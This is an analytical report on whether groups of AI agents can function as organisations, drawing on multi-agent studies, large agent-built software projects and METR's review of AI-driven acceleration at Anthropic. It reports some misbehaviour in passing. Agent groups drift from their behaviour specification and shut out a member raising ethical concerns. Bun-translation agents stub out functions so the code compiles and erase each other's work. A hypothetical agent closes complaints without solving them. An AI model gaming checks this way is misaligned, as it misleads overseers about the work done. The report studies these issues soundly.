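Forecasts have been less accurate for work outside benchmarks. Naam points out that, according to influential forecasts, AI should by 2027 be able to do tasks that take people years. He finds that between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

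## Whether many copies of a model can work as an organisation

If most large projects are bundles of shorter tasks, a large enough group of agents might be able to complete one. That depends on the third premise, that many copies of a model can work together in an organised way. The copies would have to divide the work, share what they learn and notice each other's mistakes well enough to justify the cost of running them.

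### What copies can do that staff cannot

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people focus too much on how clever each AI system will be and too little on the fact that anyone who has it can copy it. A firm may need years to find or train a second outstanding engineer, but it could run as many copies of an outstanding AI engineer as it could pay for, each with everything the original knew. Patel also imagines an AI chief executive whose copies oversee every team, so that it can base its decisions on far more detail than a human manager could absorb.

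Copying a model removes one of the usual limits on the size of firms. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) compare groups of agents with companies and list reasons why companies become less efficient as they grow. One is that a company can't duplicate a good manager or a rare talent, a limit that wouldn't apply to a workforce of copies. Another, which does apply to copies, is that communication channels multiply. Ten colleagues form 45 possible pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500. Agents read and write much faster than people, but every message still uses computation and takes up some of the recipient's limited context.

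Developers have begun to build systems in which agents' skills can be copied. OneManCompany, the software by Yu and colleagues that arranges agents like the staff of a firm, packages an agent's role, instructions and tools as a "Talent". Users can share Talents and run them on several kinds of agent software. OneManCompany also reviews each agent regularly, puts weak ones on improvement plans and eventually removes them. After each project, it turns the lessons into written procedures for the next one. A new agent can follow these procedures at once, without the time a new employee would need to learn them.

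Copies also have no rival careers, so they lack the reason to hide bad news from each other that two human managers have when they want the same promotion. But copies can still have bad incentives. Xian and colleagues point out that an agent's incentives come from the rewards that its developers or operators specify. A support agent rewarded for closing complaints may close them without solving the customers' problems, much as a badly managed employee would.

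The workforce could also combine different models. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues propose that general intelligence could first appear in a network of limited agents with complementary skills, which they call a "patchwork AGI". One agent might search legal records, another write software and a third negotiate prices, although none could do the others' work. If this is right, testing the safety of each agent on its own could miss what the network can do. This is still a hypothesis, and no experiment has yet produced such a network.

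In July 2026, hundreds of agents coordinated without anyone telling them to, so agents can coordinate on a large scale. But that doesn't show that a group would do a useful job better than a single agent.

### How much faster a large group can be

Some steps in a job have to wait for others. A company that is launching a product can translate the manual into twenty languages at once, but it can't set the final price before it has seen the results of a trial. If a share s of the job is strictly sequential and N workers divide the rest evenly, they finish sooner than one worker by a factor of

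1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that must be done in sequence limits how much extra workers can speed it up. If that part is 10% of the work, 1,000 workers finish the job 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of workers could finish it more than ten times as fast.

| Share of the job that is sequential | Speed-up with 10 workers | With 100 workers | With 1,000 workers |
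|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |

These figures overstate the speedup, because the formula leaves out the time spent on coordination. But the formula also assumes that each member of the group works only as fast as the single worker. Agents that work five times as fast as a person would also speed up the sequential steps fivefold. A group of 1,000 could then finish the job in the second row about 50 times as fast as one person, although it could not shorten a three-month trial with customers.

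The same law applies to human companies, so it doesn't show that a group of agents must do worse than a company. But because of it, someone who runs a million copies can't expect a million times the progress. Extra copies help most with work that can be split almost entirely into independent parts, such as answering customers' letters.

### How votes can remove mistakes

A large group can also use its numbers to make fewer mistakes. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 90% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps is 0.9 to the power of 1,000, which is less than one in 10⁴⁵. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reduce such mistakes by having agents vote on every step. Separate agents answer the same small question until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. If each agent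 is right with probability p, and the right answer has only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.9 and a lead of five votes, a step goes wrong about once in 59,000 times, so a job of 1,000 steps succeeds about 98% of the time. This takes an average of 6.25 votes per step. A job of a million steps would need a lead of eight votes for the same 98%, so the number of votes needed per step grows slowly as the job gets longer.

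Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER on this principle and applied it to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes just over a million moves. Each agent received the current position, the previous move and a description of the strategy, and answered with the next move and the resulting position. The position that won the vote then went to the agents responsible for the next move, who saw none of the earlier reasoning. *LEAD* (2026), which describes the same kind of one-step calls for the Tower of Hanoi and a second puzzle, explains that this isolation stops mistakes from building up in the model's context.

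MAKER made every move correctly, although its agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training. Leading reasoning models working alone had succeeded reliably only up to five or six discs. MAKER required a lead of only three votes, because GPT-4.1-mini made a mistake on about one move in a thousand when it answered briefly. At that error rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run with a three-vote lead, compared with about 35% with a two-vote lead.

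All these figures assume that the agents make mistakes independently. This was nearly true for most moves. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, the agents repeatedly got some moves wrong, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER discarded answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because a model often produces these when its reasoning has gone wrong. Discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

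Voting fails when copies share a blind spot. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer on one step 60% of the time. If copies vote until one answer leads by five votes, the wrong answer wins 88% of the time, so voting makes the mistake more likely, and asking more copies raises that chance further. A human firm can ask someone with different training. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question or mixing different models, which might help if the models' blind spots differ. But models that learned from similar text may well share some blind spots.

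### Why most work has no such steps

MAKER tested whether agents could carry out a strategy that Meyerson and colleagues included in every prompt. They chose the puzzle because it separates execution from what they call insight. A few lines of ordinary code would produce the same moves almost instantly. The result is relevant to organisations that mostly follow procedures, and Meyerson and colleagues mention tax returns and social benefits as examples.

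The method also needs steps with three properties that the Tower of Hanoi has and most work lacks. Each step must be small enough that a model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. A short description must contain everything an agent needs for the step. And correct answers from different agents must be identical, so that a program can count the votes. A product manager who asks ten agents which customers to win back may get ten different but sensible lists. A program would find no winner, and another model would have to judge which lists mean the same thing.

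Larger steps don't solve the problem. If each agent had to make ten moves before the vote, with 90% accuracy per move, it would get all ten right only 35% of the time, and the wrong answers would differ from one another. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed for a reliable result grows exponentially with the number of moves given to each agent.

Somebody also has to find the steps. The history of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that this can be a large part of a hard project. In early experiments, Meyerson and colleagues had agents propose ways to split a problem in two, vote on the proposals, and then split the parts again. The researchers call the results on multiplying large numbers promising, but leave open whether some important problems would be impossible or impractical to divide this finely.

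### One agent or several with the same resources

Developers usually give groups of agents larger steps and let them exchange messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps by comparing single agents with groups of up to four, using six benchmarks and nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each group had the same tools, instructions and maximum total number of working steps as a single agent, so an agent in a group had fewer steps than one working alone.

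The researchers tried four kinds of group. In independent groups, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. Centralised groups had a lead agent that divided the work and checked the results. In decentralised groups, all the agents discussed the task with each other. Hybrid groups had both a lead agent and some direct discussion. The table gives average success rates.

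| Task | One agent | Best kind of group | Change with the best kind | Change with the worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |
| Running a computer by text commands | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% | −19% |
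| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

On average across all the tasks, the four kinds of group did 0.3% worse than single agents. The software and text-command tests used only 20 tasks each, so the small changes there may be due to chance, but the changes in financial analysis and Minecraft are far too large to be.

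Financial analysis divides naturally into separate tasks. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third estimates the effect on its operations, and the lead agent then combines their findings. A single agent has to do all this in turn and often stops before it has looked widely enough. In Minecraft, however, each action depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone on the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised group had one agent research the recipe, a second check the stock of materials, which every agent could already see, and a third craft the wall. The first two agents used up steps that the third could have used.

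Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The office tasks are an exception, and their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it. If the pattern holds, groups of agents will lose their advantage on any given task as models improve. They would still be useful for tasks that one agent usually fails.

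In the study, independent groups amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for groups with a lead agent. These numbers estimate how much extra computation the groups used because of failures in coordination, not how much more often they failed at tasks. Their failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents.

In the study, each additional agent left fewer steps for the others, whereas a company that hires a second analyst gets more hours of work. A group with four times the resources might have done much better. Results from four agents are also weak evidence of how a thousand would perform, and all the models are now at least a year old.

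### Managers, equals and queues

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) organises agents like a company. Agents acting as chief executive, technology chief and operations chief plan the work. A drafter then writes an answer, a reviewer checks it and, if necessary, a specialist helps. Two more agents put the answer into its final form. For comparison, the researchers also had the agents discuss each question as equals.

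They tested three models on questions with known answers, so no model had to judge the results. The table shows scores out of 100 for GPT-5 mini, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets.

| Test | One agent | Group of equals | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts) | 51.3 (2,778) | 50.3 (28,479) | 69.0 (11,408) |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 29.0 (1,603) | 62.5 (13,419) | 64.8 (7,195) |
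| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 31.3 (458) | 28.8 (15,683) | 63.4 (3,245) |

The hierarchy did best on MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0 with all three models, but the group of equals did best on MuSR with the other two models. The hierarchy always used far fewer tokens than the group of equals. With GPT-5 mini, though, it used four to seven times as many as a single agent, which might also have improved with that much computation. The single agent's score of 31 is also very low for a recent model on a reading test. It probably lost many points by giving answers in the wrong form, which one agent in the hierarchy had the job of preventing.

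Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In her most successful arrangement, agents took turns in a fixed order. Each one read the finished work of all the agents before it, then chose its own role or decided to contribute nothing. On planning tasks with several stages, 16 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875 out of 1 this way, compared with 0.767 when a coordinator assigned their roles and they worked in parallel. In a smaller trial with a weaker model, agents that chose their roles at the same time did worst, because several picked the same one.

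The two studies may agree more than their titles suggest. In both successful arrangements, agents could read another agent's finished work before adding their own. Wang's reviewer reads the draft, whereas the agents under Dochkina's coordinator had only the plan. But agents that wait for each other lose the speed that made a large group attractive, because sixteen agents working in sequence need sixteen turns.

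Dochkina also tested much larger groups than the other studies in this section. On the simplest tasks, groups of 64 agents scored 0.964 and groups of 256 scored 0.967, at 4.6 times the cost. These scores were so close to the maximum that extra agents could hardly have improved them, and about 45% of the agents in the largest groups contributed nothing. The hardest tasks were the most like running a company. In them, a chief executive, lawyers and a finance chief might want different things, and nobody had all the information. Groups of 32 and 64 scored only 0.614 on these tasks.

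Dochkina generated her tasks artificially and took all her quality scores from a language model, which she acknowledges may score long answers higher. She didn't test single agents on the same tasks, so her results can help a developer choose between kinds of group but can't show that any group was worth running instead of a single agent.

### What gets lost between agents

According to Kim and colleagues, a 2025 study by Mert Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways in which groups of agents fail. These failures fall into three types: the agents have poor specifications, they misunderstand or work against each other, or nobody properly checks the result. Human organisations have the same problems, and copying a capable agent doesn't remove them.

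A less expected loss is that groups of agents can behave worse than single agents. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues from Anthropic and elsewhere gave single agents and groups 12 tasks in which the most profitable solution conflicts with good conduct. In ten of them, a consultancy of agents wrote a business proposal, for example on how a regional bank could grow. The researchers based these cases on conduct that American regulators had penalised. In the other two, a team of agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Articles with false news attracted more readers, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending the patient home.

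The researchers scored each result for its business value and for how well it followed the model's behaviour specification, the published principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. With Claude Opus 4.1, groups scored higher than single agents on business value and lower on following the specification in all three settings. With the newer Opus 4.5, both differences nearly disappeared in two of them. The table shows the groups' scores minus the single agents' scores, which were on scales from 0 to 1.

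| Setting | Business value, Opus 4.1 | Business value, Opus 4.5 | Specification, Opus 4.1 | Specification, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

The consultancy scores come from a model acting as judge. People also rated 74 of the proposals on ethics, and they too gave groups much lower scores than single agents (0.38 against 0.72), but they didn't check the business scores. The software results come from running the programs, so they don't depend on anyone's judgement.

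The agents' messages suggest two causes. First, managers divided each task into narrow parts, so an agent that only had to prepare financial projections rarely considered whether the whole plan was acceptable. An agent working alone saw the whole problem. Second, when an agent in the consultancy raised an ethical concern, the others sometimes ignored it and stopped emailing that agent. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed an evaluation that would favour false stories. Its reviewer had written a more balanced program but still approved the proposal.

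Single agents also refused some of the consultancy tasks, and a refusal scored high for conduct and low for business. With Opus 4.1, refusals account for about 22% of the difference in conduct between single agents and groups. They must also account for some of the groups' advantage in business, so that advantage comes partly from greater willingness to do the tasks rather than greater skill.

Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two OpenAI models. GPT-5-mini did much better alone, because in a group it often failed to send emails in the right format. So groups don't always behave worse than their members, but a developer can't assume that a group will follow a rule just because each member follows it alone. The same mechanism could affect any requirement that concerns the whole project, such as a budget or a promise to a customer.

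### A simulated year at a software company

Most of these experiments cover a single task. An organisation also has to keep its departments working towards the same goal for months. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (Zhu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with TaskWeave, a program that simulated a year at a software company staffed by 15 agents. A boss, managers and workers in three departments turned a yearly goal into plans for each quarter, month and week. TaskWeave stored every result with a note of who had produced it and what it relied on, so that agents could find earlier work. After each round of work, it summarised delays and obstacles, and the agents revised their plans.

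The researchers ran the company with six older models, such as GPT-4o mini. With four of them, the agents completed 71% to 82% of the items in their monthly plans on time, and 82% to 93% eventually. The other two models didn't produce monthly plans clear enough to assess. Weekly plans were easier to finish, usually because fewer steps depended on each other. When the researchers introduced events such as a new regulation or an economic downturn, the agents changed their plans in sensible directions, for example by doing more work on compliance after the regulation.

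These completion rates show that agents can keep a hierarchy of plans fairly consistent, even with weak models, if the software around them keeps good records. The rates are much weaker evidence that the company did good work, because another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the checklist for each plan and decided from summaries of the work which items the agents had completed. A marketing campaign could therefore count as a success if a summary reported that it was finished, whether or not it would have attracted any customers.

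## What groups of agents have built and how much of a research company they run

Most controlled experiments on groups of agents use tasks that one agent could attempt alone. In the first half of 2026, three developers gave groups of agents software projects that would normally need a team: building a C compiler, building a web browser, and translating a large program called Bun into another programming language. All three developers work for companies that sell AI models or coding tools, and they chose which projects to write about, so their results are probably closer to the best that groups could do at the time than to what an ordinary customer would get.

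### A compiler from sixteen agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the language C. A compiler translates code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can carry out. Carlini wanted this one to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

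Each time an agent finished a task, the software started a fresh session and the agent chose another. To claim a task, it wrote a text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the system that tracked changes to the code made the second choose again. The agents had no manager and no other way to communicate. Carlini gave some of them standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation, and the rest usually took the next most obvious problem.

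The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. It can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard test suites. Carlini doesn't estimate how long people would have needed, but says he could not have written it himself for anything like that price. At the $150 an hour that METR uses, $20,000 pays for a little over three weeks of one person's work. The agents had no internet access, though Opus 4.6 had presumably seen the code of existing compilers in training.

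Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. He kept the test output short so it wouldn't fill the agents' context. He also let them run a small sample of the tests, since they would otherwise spend hours on the full set. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to stop such changes.

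Carlini also had to find a way to split the work himself when the agents began duplicating it. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the kernel was a single huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs.

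Carlini reports that the agents never managed to write the part that produces the 16-bit code an ordinary PC needs to start Linux, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. Their assembler and linker were still unreliable. Even with every optimisation on, the compiler produces slower programs than GCC does with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems and mostly failed, which suggests that more sessions with the same model would not have helped much.

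Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the code. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), Lattner was generally impressed, but saw the project as evidence that AI automates implementation and so makes design and long-term maintenance more important.

### A browser from hundreds of agents

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, used far more agents to write a web browser in January 2026. Lin's first design, described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, was much like Carlini's. The agents were equals, and they claimed tasks in a shared file that only one could change at a time. Some kept the file locked too long or failed to unlock it, and twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three.

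Lin then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's edit only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This removed the queue, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for getting the whole browser to work.

The successful version had a hierarchy. Planners explored the code, created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Workers each completed one task without talking to other workers. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh so that the agents didn't drift from the goal. Lin had also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

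Tests may explain why Carlini's sixteen agents of equal rank did well when Lin's twenty did not. Each of Carlini's agents had a definite job, to fix a failing test, and could tell the job was done when the test passed. This left less for a planner to do. The models also differed. Lin mostly favoured GPT-5.2, and found that Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Carlini's model, tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

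The browser, called FastRender, took close to a week to build and has over a million lines of code. Lin writes that hundreds of agents ran at once, while Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, puts the total in the thousands. Lin doesn't give a dollar cost but says the agents used trillions of tokens. At the average price Carlini paid, one trillion tokens would cost about $9 million, though prices vary so much that Cursor may have paid far less.

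At a million lines, FastRender is ten times as long as the compiler, but length is a poor measure of a program. Lin doesn't report how many websites it displays correctly, and he claims real progress on an ambitious project rather than a finished product. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, had predicted earlier that month that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. FastRender isn't a full browser yet, but it suggests that one could be built sooner than that.

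Cursor also used long-running agents on its own products, where the results are easier to judge. Agents spent over three weeks moving its editor from one interface toolkit to another, adding 266,000 lines of code and deleting 193,000. The new code passed the automatic checks, but Lin says it still needed careful review. In another project, an agent made video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor accepted the code for release.

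### Bun in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running on an early version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and its creator estimated that a small team would need a full year to translate them, with all other work frozen. He wanted to switch because he was tired of crashes caused by mistakes in handling memory, many of which Rust's compiler rejects. Users download Bun more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025.

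Sumner first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. He used about 50 workflows. In a typical one, an agent wrote or repaired code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made corrections. At the busiest times, 64 agents worked at once.

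According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation itself took about two days, and none of the resulting code ran. Sumner counted about 16,000 errors from the Rust compiler, which he divided among the agents. Bun's own tests, which make about a million checks, came next. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and on 14 May the new version passed the tests on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

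Sumner supervised for most of the 11 days. When the agents went wrong, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, several agents ran commands that erased each other's work, so he banned those commands. Later he asked them to make every part of the program compile, and they replaced the troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

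The reviewers were also copies of Claude, so they might have tended to overlook each other's mistakes. Sumner tried to prevent this by showing them only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and telling them to assume the code was wrong. In one case the new code compiled and looked sensible, but a reviewer noticed that it would free the same memory twice. Copies can therefore catch at least some of each other's errors, but the bugs they found don't show how many they missed.

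Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. It starts 10% faster on Linux, and otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison inspected his copy of Claude Code and found signs of a Bun version that had not been officially released, which supports the claim. However, the translation is deliberately literal, and some of it is in sections marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler doesn't guarantee correct handling of memory. Sumner planned to reduce these later, so Bun had not yet gained all the safety that the move was meant to provide.

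If a small team means five people, it works 10,000 hours in a year, about 250 times the reported horizon of a work week. Both figures can be right because each agent did only a fragment of the job, as Cotra would expect. But a translation is unusually easy to split, since the people who wrote the original had already divided it into files and decided what each should do.

### What the agents could copy and check

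In each project, the agents were making a kind of product that already existed.

| | C compiler | Browser | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing product | GCC, which the agents could run for comparison | Other browsers | The complete original program |
| Description of correct behaviour | The C language and compatibility with GCC | The published standards for web pages | Whatever the original did |
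| Tests | Standard test suites and well-known programs to compile | Lin reports no results | About a million checks |
| Outcome | Compiles many programs, but can't replace GCC | A browser of unreported quality | In everyday use |

The project with the most guidance had the most useful outcome. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the models improved between January and May, so Fable 5 might have produced a better compiler or browser too. But details in the accounts also suggest that guidance matters. Carlini's agents got stuck when the tests stopped supplying separate tasks, and Sumner's agents, when asked to make the code compile, deleted the parts that didn't.

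This is good evidence that groups of agents can meet the product standard on some large jobs, most clearly on Bun. It is much weaker evidence about work where nobody can say in advance what the finished product should do. Sumner had to decide whether Bun should change language. He considered C++ and a stricter style of Zig, and chose to translate everything at once instead of bit by bit. He calls the method and the timing of the change the only two big questions, and says "everything else is tactics", which the agents handled.

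### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A research company has to keep deciding what to try next, whereas a software project can end when the product works. Anthropic is a useful test of how much of that work agents can do, because its staff use them heavily and its main product, a better model, is scored on benchmarks. METR examined the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. According to Zvi, the material it could study included scores for unreleased models, records of training and computation, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews.

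METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express reports that their scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae notes that Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR judges overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

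METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the current acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On a simple reading, if Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace, it would move at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic cut details from METR's report of about 100 pages. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR's independence is a reason to take the estimate seriously, but readers still have to rely on its judgement.

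The published scores also allow a less dramatic interpretation. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports Toby Ord's objection that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left in. He may be right, but his reply relies on evidence that readers can't see.

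Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with its rivals' models instead of its own earlier ones. Anthropic may partly have been catching up, which is easier than leading. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by what he found.

Naam reports that two other economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, looked at what Anthropic put into its research and found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This conflicts with METR less than it seems to, because METR ruled out only an acceleration in training computation. A company can also spend more on staff, data, experiments and running agents. Money spent on running agents counts both as greater spending and as AI's contribution. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from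 AI.

Anthropic's safety policy treats two years of progress in one, a factor of two, as a threshold for stronger precautions. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled (Benzinga, 2026). According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private data and thought the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic has since stated in its stock market listing filing that it has crossed the threshold, partly because of what it expects from its next models.

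### Why individual speed-ups are a poor guide

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates for themselves. In informal Slack polls, those who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR calls these polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

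METR's own experiments give it reason to distrust such answers. In early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools. Programmers who had taken part before took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the experiment missed some of the programmers and tasks that stood to benefit most. It also found that the programmers' own estimates could be quite unreliable.

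The amount of code is a more objective measure, but it covers only part of the work. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, but he calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. That is a large assumption, since agents often write more code than a job needs. Some of his colleagues at METR also disagree with his conclusion.

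### Speeding up a company and replacing it

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work from start to finish while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the rise is too large to be explained by rating errors alone.

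By Amdahl's law, if Claude's 26% took no time and the staff did the other 74% at their old pace, the company would work 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To reach METR's doubling, it would also need AI to help people with the work they still lead. Anthropic's researchers similarly told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI as an assistant, not from work it did on its own. One described finding promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked.

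The staff's twelvefold estimate could also be accurate for part of their work without contradicting METR. If AI made 55% of a company's work 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the rest, the company as a whole would work about twice as fast.

A company can therefore become much faster while still depending on its staff. If agents did 95% of the work instantly, the company could move 20 times as fast, but it would still stop if the people doing the other 5% stopped working. METR (2026) thought an earlier Anthropic risk report had overlooked a related possibility, that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Conversely, agents that filled every role at the same pace as the people they replaced would fully automate the company without making it faster.

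Whether AI could replace a research company depends on which tasks people still have to do. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. But its study concerned research and development, which is only part of what Anthropic does. During the same months, people at the company also decided to open its records to METR, chose what to remove from the report, and prepared to sell shares to the public.

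## Whether better planning gives the power of an organisation

The argument's fourth premise is that a system that plans and works as well as an organisation would achieve what organisations achieve, or even prevail against them. Critics reply that better planning may bring little advantage, because nobody can predict the world far ahead, and that organisations owe much of their power to things other than planning. For example, even if agents could do all of Anthropic's research, they would not have its customers, money or contracts.

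### How far ahead planning pays

In 2022, Barak and Edelman doubted that an all-AI firm would have much advantage over a human-led one with AI tools. They accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody may build an AI that forms strategies lasting years. But they think that, because the future is unpredictable, skill at processing information helps less the further ahead a planner has to look.

Suppose a company's sales forecast starts with an error of 1%, and the error doubles every three months as customers and competitors react to each other. After a year the error is 16%, and after 20 months it is about 100%, so the forecast is useless. A planner with ten times more accurate information starts with an error of 0.1% and reaches the same point after 30 months. Another tenfold improvement extends this to 40 months. Real markets don't follow such a neat rule, but Barak and Edelman point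 out a similar pattern in weather forecasting, where elaborate models are much better than simple ones over a few days but lose most of that advantage over longer periods.

However, a company can revise its plans every week instead of following its first forecast for 20 months. The advantage then goes to whoever notices a change and responds first. Agents that work faster than people could do well at this without being especially good at long-range planning. Small advantages also accumulate. If better decisions made one company grow 2% more each quarter than an otherwise identical competitor, it would be 2.2 times the competitor's size after ten years.

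Barak and Edelman can answer that the human-led competitor would have fast AI tools too. The question is then whether the human chief executive holds the company back. In chess, human partners eventually did hold their teams back. Teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and they presume that the human partner would now be superfluous. They expect business to be different, because nobody can calculate the responses of customers and governments the way a program calculates chess moves.

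Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. But the same data show that executives of larger companies scored higher than executives of smaller ones, so the skill may well matter. And a comparison among people can't show what a system far outside the human range would achieve.

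### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument that is easier to test. They think that people lose badly to computers in chess because people are slow, and that few real tasks depend so heavily on speed. They argue that in many other tasks, part of the outcome is random and people already do nearly as well as possible.

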